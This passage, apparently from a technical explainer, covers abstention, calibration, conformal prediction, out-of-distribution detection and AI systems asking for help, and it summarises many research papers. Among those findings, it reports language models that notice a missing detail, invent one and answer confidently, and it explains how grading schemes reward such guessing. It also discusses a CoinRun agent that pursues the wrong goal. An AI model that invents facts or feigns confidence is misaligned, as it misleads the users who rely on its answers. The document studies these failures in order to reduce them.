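The lawsuit notice could get past both checks, because it resembles ordinary automated mail and the assistant's 90 per cent confidence is well above the threshold for newsletters.

### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Chow's rule treats the probabilities as known, but in practice a system has to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when those estimates are wrong. Small errors in the estimates matter a lot when the stakes are high. If a mistake carries a penalty of 100 and a question a penalty of 2, an assistant that reports 98 per cent confidence when the true figure is 94 will act, even though the expected penalty for acting is 6. The paper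 proposes a separate threshold for each category, which could help if, for instance, the assistant were overconfident about deleting messages but not about keeping them.

Even when a figure of 90 per cent is accurate, the remaining doubt may be aleatoric, as with the newsletters, or epistemic, as with the lawsuit notice. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) replaces expected loss with expected regret. Regret is how much worse a system does than an ideal predictor that receives the same input but knows the true pattern behind the data. The system abstains when its expected regret is greater than the penalty for abstaining.

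If every mistake counts as 1, the calculation is short. Let P be the overall probability that the favoured action is right. Let M be the average probability of choosing correctly if the system first learned which of its hypotheses was true. Then

total uncertainty = 1 − P

epistemic uncertainty = M − P

The difference between the two, 1 − M, is the aleatoric part.

Suppose first that the system is deciding whether to delete a newsletter, and past decisions have firmly established that the user deletes nine in ten, with no visible pattern. Every remaining hypothesis gives a 90 per cent chance that the user would delete this one, so P and M are both 0.9. The total uncertainty is 0.1 and the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

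For the lawsuit notice, suppose the assistant gives a 90 per cent probability to "this user deletes all automated mail" and 10 per cent to "this user keeps legal notices". P is again 0.9. But if the assistant learned which hypothesis was true, it would know exactly what to do, so M is 1 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.1. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.05, the assistant should ask about both messages under Chow's rule, but under Franc and Paplham's rule it should delete the newsletter and ask only about the notice.

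The epistemic rule makes sense if whoever takes over the case has no better information than the system, since handing over a coin toss doesn't make it more predictable. But the user probably knows whether they want a particular newsletter, so asking them would remove the whole 10 per cent risk. Chow's comparison is therefore the right one for deciding whether to ask the user. The epistemic rule is more useful for finding cases where the training data are too thin.

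Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated data, fitting models to noisy points from randomly drawn cubic curves and averaging over 3,000 trials. The rule had the lowest regret across coverage levels for every size of training set, as expected, because it is designed to minimise regret. When data were scarce, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, since most of the uncertainty was epistemic. The simulation was simple enough for exact calculation, but real applications would need heavy approximation.

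The calculation also covers only the hypotheses that the system considers. If the assistant never considers that the user might treat legal notices differently, M equals P and the rule gives no reason to ask.

### Who sets the costs?

These methods mostly require someone outside the system to set the penalties. Franc and Paplham call the penalty for abstaining "user-specified", and Cortes and colleagues call it "pre-specified". Dalitz admits that such penalties are often hard to quantify and so partly arbitrary.

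*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models should state the penalty for mistakes in their instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. For a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. This is Chow's rule on a different scale. A mistake scores 10 points less than a correct answer and abstaining scores 1 point less, so the rule gives a threshold of 1 − 1/10, or 90 per cent.

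Telling a model the penalty for a mistake doesn't ensure that the penalty affects its decision to abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and found that this barely changed how often models abstained. The researchers then applied the confidence threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to just below zero. But a model that always abstained would have scored exactly zero, better than any of the ten, so much of the gain probably came from answering fewer questions.

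*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence did help predict when four models abstained. The two results are compatible because a model may decline the questions it is least sure about without becoming more cautious when the penalty rises.

Training may be part of the reason. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a common training method that compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the spread of those scores. When the answers receive only two different scores, this division removes the size of the penalty, so the model learns the same thing from losing 1 point as from losing 9. The researchers dropped the division, adjusted the rewards to keep training stable, and told a small model what accuracy to aim for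 on the questions it answered. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions the model abstained on rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, which was still below the highest target.

Few email users would say how bad it would be to wrongly delete each kind of message, so an assistant also has to infer some of these penalties. They depend on what the user cares about, and evidence that doesn't settle whether to delete the lawsuit notice may not settle how much the notice matters either. An assistant that has learned from newsletters to assign a wrong deletion a penalty of about 5 will apply the 60 per cent threshold to the lawsuit notice and delete it.

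Allowing for uncertainty about the harm from a mistake helps only if the assistant considers whether that harm is related to its chance of being wrong. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that it should delete the notice, and asking first does 2 units of harm. It gives a 10 per cent probability that the notice is important, in which case a wrong deletion does 100 units of harm instead of 5. If deletion is wrong precisely when the notice is important, the expected harm from deleting is 0.1 × 100 = 10, five times the harm from asking. An assistant that treats the chance of a mistake and its harm as unrelated would instead calculate the average harm from a mistake as 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. The required confidence would then be about 86 per cent, so it would delete the notice.

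Users can judge well how much a question annoys them, but they may be worse at judging the harm a mistake would do, especially if it would fall on someone else, such as their employer. Designers can reduce the guesswork by assigning penalties to actions as well as messages, such as a high penalty for any wrong permanent deletion and a low one for wrongly moving a message to a recoverable trash folder. With a deletion penalty of 100, the assistant would also have to ask before permanently deleting a newsletter at 90 per cent confidence, but it could still move the newsletter to the trash without asking.

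## Can the system's confidence be trusted?

Under Chow's rule, a system acts once its confidence passes a threshold, so its decisions are only as reliable as that confidence. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster gives.

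### Why calibration isn't enough

Suppose two perfectly calibrated assistants handle the same 100 messages, and each favours the right action for 80 of them. The first reports 80 per cent confidence every time. The second reports 98 per cent confidence for 50 messages and gets 49 of them right. It reports 62 per cent for the other 50 and gets 31 right.

If the user sets a threshold of 95 per cent, the second assistant acts on 50 messages, makes one mistake and asks about the rest. The first assistant asks about all 100. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the first assistant would ask about none and make 20 mistakes. Because its confidence doesn't rank the messages, it could halve its questions only by choosing at random which messages to ask about, which would leave about ten mistakes.

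A third assistant might report 70 per cent wherever the second reports 98, and 40 per cent wherever the second reports 62. It is badly calibrated, but a designer who checks its figures against past decisions can set the threshold at 70 and get the same result as with the second assistant. Calibration matters most when a designer wants to calculate the threshold directly from the harm done by mistakes and the burden of asking questions.

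Calibration is also an average over all the messages given the same confidence score. An assistant that reports 90 per cent confidence for 200 messages and gets 180 right is calibrated, even if its 20 mistakes include every legal notice the user received.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to determine how far to rely on a system's confidence. It returns a set of possible actions instead of a single one, and the user chooses how often the set should contain the right action. Researchers in this field call that rate coverage, which is a different quantity from the share of cases on which a system acts.

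Suppose that for each message, the email assistant divides its confidence among three actions: delete, archive and keep. Split conformal prediction, the usual version of the method, has four steps.

1. Collect calibration cases. These are messages that played no part in training and for which the user has confirmed the right action. Here there are 19.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the assistant's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the right action surprised the assistant. In order, the 19 scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.29, 0.36, 0.45, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.92.
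3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε and find the cutoff. With N cases, the cutoff is the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. For an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.70.
4. For a new message, put into the prediction set every action with a confidence of at least 1 minus the cutoff, which is 30 per cent.

The assistant acts if the set contains one action, and asks if it contains more.

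| New message | Delete | Archive | Keep | Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery update | 94% | 4% | 2% | delete | deletes it |
| Event reminder | 48% | 10% | 42% | delete, keep | asks |
| Lawsuit notice | 90% | 6% | 4% | delete | deletes it |

The set contains the right action with a probability of at least 90 per cent if the messages are exchangeable, meaning that the 19 old messages and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set misses the right action only if that score is above the 18th-lowest old score, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent.

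The guarantee holds even if the assistant's confidence is inaccurate. Inaccurate confidence raises the cutoff, which makes the sets larger and leads the assistant to ask more questions.

A lower target error rate also means more questions. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the cutoff is the 19th score, 0.92, so any action with at least 8 per cent confidence enters the set. The assistant then has to offer all three actions for the event reminder, yet it still deletes the lawsuit notice without asking. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the cutoff would be the 20th score, but there are only 19, so every set has to contain every action. At least 99 calibration cases are needed for that cutoff to exist.

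The 90 per cent is also an average over all the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. With only 19 cases, the designer has about a 1 in 12 chance of drawing a sample whose cutoff captures the right action less than 80 per cent of the time. A larger sample makes this much less likely.

### Robots that ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses this method to decide when a robot should ask a person what they meant. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter from A to E, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Letters are easier to compare than full descriptions because a language model gives a long sentence a lower probability than a short one just for being long. If someone says "place the bowl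 in the microwave" and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should end up with two options in its set and ask which bowl to use.

The team calibrated the system on a sample of 400 scenarios and adjusted the cutoff so that the target would hold for 99 per cent of the samples they might have drawn. They then tested the system on real robots. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The language model had information about only some of these preferences. In another experiment, a mobile robot put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen.

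The comparison method added options in order of confidence, highest first, until their combined confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold so that the method chose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

| Experiment | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Adding up confidence | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
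| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Adding up confidence | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo reached its target for choosing the right plan in both experiments. The kitchen robot completed tasks less often than that target because the guarantee covers the choice of step, not whether the robot can physically carry it out. Reaching the target also required frequent help. In food sorting, where the target was only 75 per cent, the robot asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

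When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the new model was biased towards the letters D and E, whatever options they stood for. The system still chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time, but it needed help in 86 per cent of tasks, up from 67 per cent. The method should ask for more help when the model is worse, but few people would keep a robot that asked that often.

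Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions the system asks. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) noted in *CoFineLLM* that developers train language models without regard to prediction sets and apply the conformal step only afterwards. They recalculated the cutoff repeatedly during training and penalized the model for including other actions in the set, but only when the set also contained the right one. The model therefore learns to include the right action before it learns to exclude the others. In simulated robot tasks, it needed less help than models trained in the ordinary way. *ENCP* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to robots that navigate by written directions.

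### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift because a new case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the user's employer is sued and legal notices come to make up a fifth of the user's mail. The assistant gives the right action, "keep", only 4 per cent confidence for each notice. Every notice therefore has a score of 0.96, higher than all 19 calibration scores, and the prediction set leaves out "keep". Even if the set still contains the right action for 90 per cent of the other messages, the overall rate falls to 72 per cent.

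Nor does the assistant get any warning. It computes the sets exactly as before, and they look as decisive as ever.

Even without any shift, the guarantee can fail to protect a rare kind of message. If one message in 4,000 is a legal notice, the assistant can delete every legal notice and still meet a 90 per cent target, because the guarantee is an average over all messages. Designers could calibrate separately on legal notices, but only if they knew in advance that this was necessary and had enough examples.

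A system can also cause the shift itself. Ren and colleagues point out that a robot's first step changes what it sees before the second, so the steps of a task are not interchangeable samples. They therefore treat each whole task as one case and score it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. The guarantee then covers the entire task, provided that new tasks come from the same mix as the calibration tasks. They suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases in the home where it will work, with the owner stating what they wanted each time. That would help at first, but those cases could become less representative as the home and its owner change.

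Statisticians can correct for some shifts if they know how the mix has changed, by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. But this can't correct for a shift towards legal notices if the calibration set contains none. Robust versions of the method, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies to planning, enlarge the sets to allow for a shift of limited size, so someone has to judge how large the shift could be. Wang and colleagues found that their trained planner performed well in hardware tests with tasks and surroundings unlike those it was calibrated on, which is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

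### Why language models guess

Language models would need less outside correction if their training taught them to express doubt. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, tends to produce good calibration. If a model consistently gave plausible text too much or too little probability, rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes it towards the right scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

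*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes much of models' overconfidence to how they are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. Suppose a test asks a model to "clear out last week's automated messages", and the examiner has one of three possible readings in mind. A model that finds all three equally likely scores a third of a point on average by guessing and nothing by asking. Guessing scores better on average whatever the model believes, since even a small chance of being right is worth more than zero. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

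The paper's remedy is the penalty already described, t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, where t is the confidence threshold stated in the test. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0, where t is the stated confidence threshold. If the system's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), so answering is better when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The system should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

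For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent confident gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70 per cent confident loses 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would in fact correspond to a threshold of two thirds.)

Examiners can use this to check a model that never reports a probability. They ask the same questions with different thresholds and see whether the model answers fewer of them, and more accurately, as the threshold rises. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. Models that ignore the size of the penalty, like those in the previous section, would do badly on this test.

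Another remedy is to reward accurate confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence figure with each answer. They combined the usual reward for a right answer with a penalty based on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and states 70 per cent confidence, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest it can get. If it claims to be certain, the penalty rises to 0.3. The researchers found that training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

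Both remedies need a grader who knows the right answer, and that is harder to provide when the uncertainty is about what someone meant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody can detect the mismatch from the question and answer alone, and the paper leaves such cases outside its definition of an error. Examiners can test for them only if they record in advance what the user meant or mark the request as ambiguous.

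### How well models notice an unclear request

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question. The benchmark treats a missing fact separately from unclear intent. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram is missing a fact if it omits the dog's weight, but when someone asks who the prime minister is without naming a country, it is unclear which prime minister they mean.

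The models, from 2024 and early 2025, handled questions with no known answer fairly well but struggled with most other kinds. Size hardly helped, as versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. When the researchers removed everything about the patient from one set of medical questions, the models almost never abstained, even though they no longer had enough information to answer.

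Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24 per cent on average, while accuracy on answerable questions rose. Letting the models reason for longer generally improved their answers but not their abstention. The reasoning often included a statement that a detail was missing, but the model then filled in an invented one and gave a definite answer.

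That 24 per cent figure comes from only two models, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning versions were much worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't reflect them. This fits the grading argument, because training that rewards only right answers doesn't reward a model for abstaining when it is uncertain.

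The clearest evidence on intent comes from questions to household robots. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of homes and collected 500 questions those people might ask a robot there. The researchers judged that 32.4 per cent of the questions lacked the information needed for an answer. They then had annotators write 1,636 questions of this kind and measured how often models and people abstained.

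| Kind of question | Example | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | "What is on the white cabinet?", when there are several | 10.6% | 88.6% |
| Depends on preference | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Information not available | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.3% | 99.1% |

Models were nearly as good as people at detecting that they hadn't seen who moved a vase, but far worse at detecting that a question could refer to several cabinets. The low figure for preferences is less worrying, since a robot that offers an opinion on a painting does little harm, and a quarter of the human replies didn't abstain either. But picking one of several cabinets without mentioning the others is the same mistake an assistant makes when it settles on one reading of an instruction. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer ones may do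 better, but Wu and colleagues found that scale, prompting and reasoning each brought only marginal gains.

### Training models to abstain

If models guess because training rewards guessing, changing the rewards should help. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tried this on a small model with 3 billion parameters. About 30 per cent of the questions used in its reinforcement learning were unanswerable. On these, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and it lost 1 point for "I don't know".

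After training, the model abstained on 68.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions in the researchers' own test, up from 9.4 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, abstained on 52.2 per cent. The trained model also identified the missing information in 55.1 per cent of cases, up from 0.6 per cent. It wrongly answered "I don't know" to 20.4 per cent of answerable questions, slightly more than the 18.8 per cent before training.

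Liang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When trained without unanswerable questions, the model abstained on only 4.4 per cent of them, though it answered more of the answerable ones correctly. Without the penalty for needless abstention, it abstained on 82.4 per cent of unanswerable questions but also on 36.2 per cent of answerable ones. So the reward largely determines whether a model errs by answering when it should abstain or by abstaining when it should answer.

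Unlike the grading scheme with a confidence threshold, these rewards give a wrong answer to an answerable question a score of zero and deduct a point for "I don't know", so even a hopeless guess is better than abstaining. The model should abstain only when something is likely to be missing from the question. Suppose it would solve 80 per cent of answerable questions and identify any gap correctly. If u is the probability that something is missing, abstaining earns 2u − 1 on average and answering earns 0.8 × (1 − u). Abstaining is better only when u is above about 64 per cent. The scheme therefore trains a model to spot gaps, but not to abstain when a complete question is too hard for it.

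Tsvilodub and colleagues started from how people handle incomplete questions. In an experiment whose results they based on 83 participants, people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. Reasoning models tended to write more when a question was unanswerable, although they typically noticed the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The researchers therefore designed a reward that favours stopping at that point:

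reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here accuracy is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences in total scores 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences instead, it scores about 0.92.

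Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, training with the new reward made the reasoning 44 per cent shorter and improved abstention by 14.7 per cent on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. However, rewarding accuracy alone taught abstention as well or better. For the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises, abstention rose from 69 per cent to 77 with the new reward and to 85 with the accuracy-only reward. The new reward led to shorter reasoning and slightly better answers to answerable questions than the accuracy-only reward did. Most of the improvement in abstention probably came from including unanswerable questions, which made up about 60 per cent of the training data, and giving credit for declining them.

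Neither result establishes that training helps with unclear intent. Liang and colleagues explicitly limit their study to questions whose meaning is clear, such as a maths problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. Tsvilodub and colleagues group unclear intent with missing facts in their breakdown. Wu and colleagues trained models on ambiguous questions put to robots and found that the models came to rely on cues in the wording instead of checking what was in the room.

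Models may also have more difficulty learning to recognize unclear intent from rewards of this kind. A model that tries to solve for an undefined y will eventually be unable to continue, but an assistant told to clear out automated messages can misread the instruction and still carry it out in full.

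## How can a system tell that a case is new?

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, checks whether an input resembles the training data, whereas a confidence score ranks the answers a system can already give. A detector scores how unusual each input is, and the system abstains when the score passes a threshold. Designers usually have no examples of the cases they want to catch, so they set the threshold using familiar ones, for instance so that the detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary mail.

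### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector scores a case by the highest probability that the classifier gives any action, and treats a low score as a sign that the case is new. If the email assistant's classifier gives an event reminder 48 per cent for deletion, 10 for archiving and 42 for keeping, the score is 0.48, and the assistant would abstain under a threshold of 0.6. Some variants use the gap between the top two probabilities, which is 0.06 here, or entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Others use logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same 88 and 12 per cent as logits of 1 and −1, so the conversion discards information that a detector might use.

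The event reminder is a familiar case, but the assistant can't tell whether the user wants it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines photographs that show several objects at once, taken from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are often unsure how to label these photographs. Detectors based on output confidence gave a new image a higher novelty score than one of these photographs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The opposite error, treating new images as familiar, is also common. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, 14 classifiers accepted more than 60 per cent of new ones on average, because they were confident about them.

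A second kind of detector measures the distance to past cases. Suppose the assistant describes each message by its number of links and its length in hundreds of words. A new message with no links and 4,000 words is the point (0, 40). If the nearest past message is at (3, 36), the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If most past messages lie within 2 of their nearest neighbour, the new one is unusually far from past messages. A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, measures from the centre of each category and allows for how much each feature normally varies. Another method, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map ordinary cases as close as possible to a single point, then scores each new case by its distance from that point.

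How well distance detects a new case depends on the features used to measure it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. Irrelevant features also make detection worse. In larger classifiers, keeping only the features that best separated familiar images from one set of new ones improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers had to look at the new images to choose those features, and features chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

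Density detectors learn how common each kind of input is and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that can be applied to message length. Suppose the lengths of ordinary messages, measured relative to their average, follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the lengths of legal notices follow the same curve centred on 2. The density of ordinary mail is 0.054 at both 2 and −2, so the detector gives very long and very short messages the same score. But a length of 2 is about seven times as common among legal notices as in ordinary mail, while a length of −2 is about 400 times rarer. Using this difference requires some idea of what the new cases look like, which the detector can't learn from ordinary mail. A better model of familiar data can also be a worse detector. When Li and colleagues deliberately degraded a density model of ImageNet features, it became steadily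 better at detecting new images.

The last kind measures how much predictions differ within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting settings. If five models each give deletion a probability of 60 per cent, their predictions match, and each shows uncertainty. If three give it 100 per cent and two give it 0, the average is still 60 per cent, but the models have learned different rules that give different answers in this case. An ensemble can therefore help distinguish some epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, and developers also build ensembles of reward models for this purpose.

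However, models that learned from the same decisions can share a mistake and agree on the wrong answer for a new case. More data of the same kind may not help. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which averages over a distribution of plausible models, and found that it got worse at detecting new inputs as the training set grew. The plausible models converged, so they agreed on new inputs as well as familiar ones.

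### A CoinRun agent with a mentor

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that developers can train an agent in situations that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute. Without such situations, the agent might still notice that something has changed and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right and ignore the coin.

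They gave such an agent a mentor, a trusted source that a system can query. The mentor was a second agent that had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's action for one time step. A run earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The researchers deducted no points for asking, because the burden of a question varies so much between applications. They compared methods at equal rates of asking and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

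Five of the methods used the agent's action probabilities. Depending on the method, the agent asked for help when its highest probability or logit was low, when the probability or logit of the action it had picked was low, or when the entropy was high. The thresholds came from training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of those recorded on the original levels. On the new levels, this made it ask on almost exactly 20 per cent of time steps. If moving the coin had made the agent less confident, it should have asked more often.

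All five methods did better than an agent that never asked, even when they asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already gone past the coin. It seldom asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the one real difference from training.

The researchers then applied Deep SVDD to the agent's observations. One version used the raw screen image and did barely better than the action-based methods, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. The other used the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer and did clearly better. With this version, the agent asked for help throughout the level, not just at the end, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

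An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed all five action-based methods and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because many came early, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better a method could do, they trained two policies for asking on the new levels themselves. This isn't practical, since a designer with access to those levels could train the agent on them instead. Both policies far outperformed every other method, and even the mentor playing alone. The policy given the screen image asked on 11.4 per cent of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal state asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. It had learned to ask near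 ledges, where coins often were and where the mentor's advice on jumping was useful.

The paper concludes that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, so no detector that reads this state could respond to the coin's new position. That would explain why the action-based methods asked too late. The evidence is indirect, since a policy might ask near ledges because that works well enough, even if a faint trace of the coin were available. But the conclusion fits what Langosco and colleagues found, which is that the coin had no discernible effect on their agents' estimates of future reward. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the agent did not need to keep track of it.

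### Does the problem go beyond CoinRun?

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including simple mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. As before, the agent had mastered its training tasks without help and then faced different tasks with an expert available. This time, each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. With α at 1, an agent that always asked for help would end up with a reward of about zero. The researchers varied α from low to high and combined the results into one score.

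A designer also has to choose a threshold without seeing the new tasks. The paper handles this by simulating the problem on the old tasks, where a deliberately undertrained version of the agent asks the fully trained version for help. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The simulation requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will perform on the new tasks, and the paper's tests exclude environments where a realistic simulation couldn't be built.

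No single method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Picking the best candidate threshold would have helped little in most environments. But replacing the candidates with policies trained on the new tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19, which suggests that a threshold on one score is too crude a rule, wherever the designer sets it. Among these trained policies, those given the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those given only the agent's internal state or action probabilities, so the blind spot in CoinRun looks fairly general.

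Methods based on the agent's logits clearly beat Deep SVDD, a distance-based method, in 10 environments. This is weak evidence against distance-based detection in general, because the researchers used Deep SVDD with its default settings. The experts were also simulated, and real people are slower and less consistent.

More recent work supports training a system to decide when to ask for help. In simulations of a robot exploring an area, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) found that a learned policy covered more ground and made more progress per request than rules based on thresholds. Timing also matters. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates a robot's monitor by how rarely it raises false alarms and how early it detects a failure. An agent that asks for help at the far wall would do badly on early detection.

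Even an early alarm is useless if nothing can be done about it. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a simulated robot to the same moment several times and compares carrying on with recovering or starting again. It finds that a monitor can predict failures well even when its alarms aren't worth acting on. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that try to adjust by themselves, because detecting that conditions have changed isn't enough to determine what to do differently.

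### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsettled

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors fail because they don't test whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Confidence-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to use, and distance-based detectors measure how unusual the input's features are.

They also tested two obvious fixes. One is the extra category for unknown cases that Dalitz warned against. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, given cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things, recognised that bottles and cans were neither, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice. The other fix is to train the classifier to have low confidence on a broad set of unusual images. This improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, such as in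 noisy pictures. Users would similarly complain if an assistant stopped at every newsletter with a new layout.

Even a perfect answer to the question that Li and colleagues prefer would not be enough for inferring intent. The user's past decisions settle what to do with the first newsletter from a new shop, even though its source is new, but not what to do with the automated photo "memories", which come from a familiar source. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues more generally that a classifier's monitor should catch inputs that the classifier will get wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. It shows that the best detector of unfamiliar data isn't always the best detector of errors.

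In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 96 per cent accuracy. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar examples, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 95 per cent of examples from a second collection and 92 per cent from a third. A detector that ignored its input would have done about as well. But the second collection contains the same kind of question as the familiar examples, so the model may have answered many of them correctly, in which case abstaining on them would have been a mistake.

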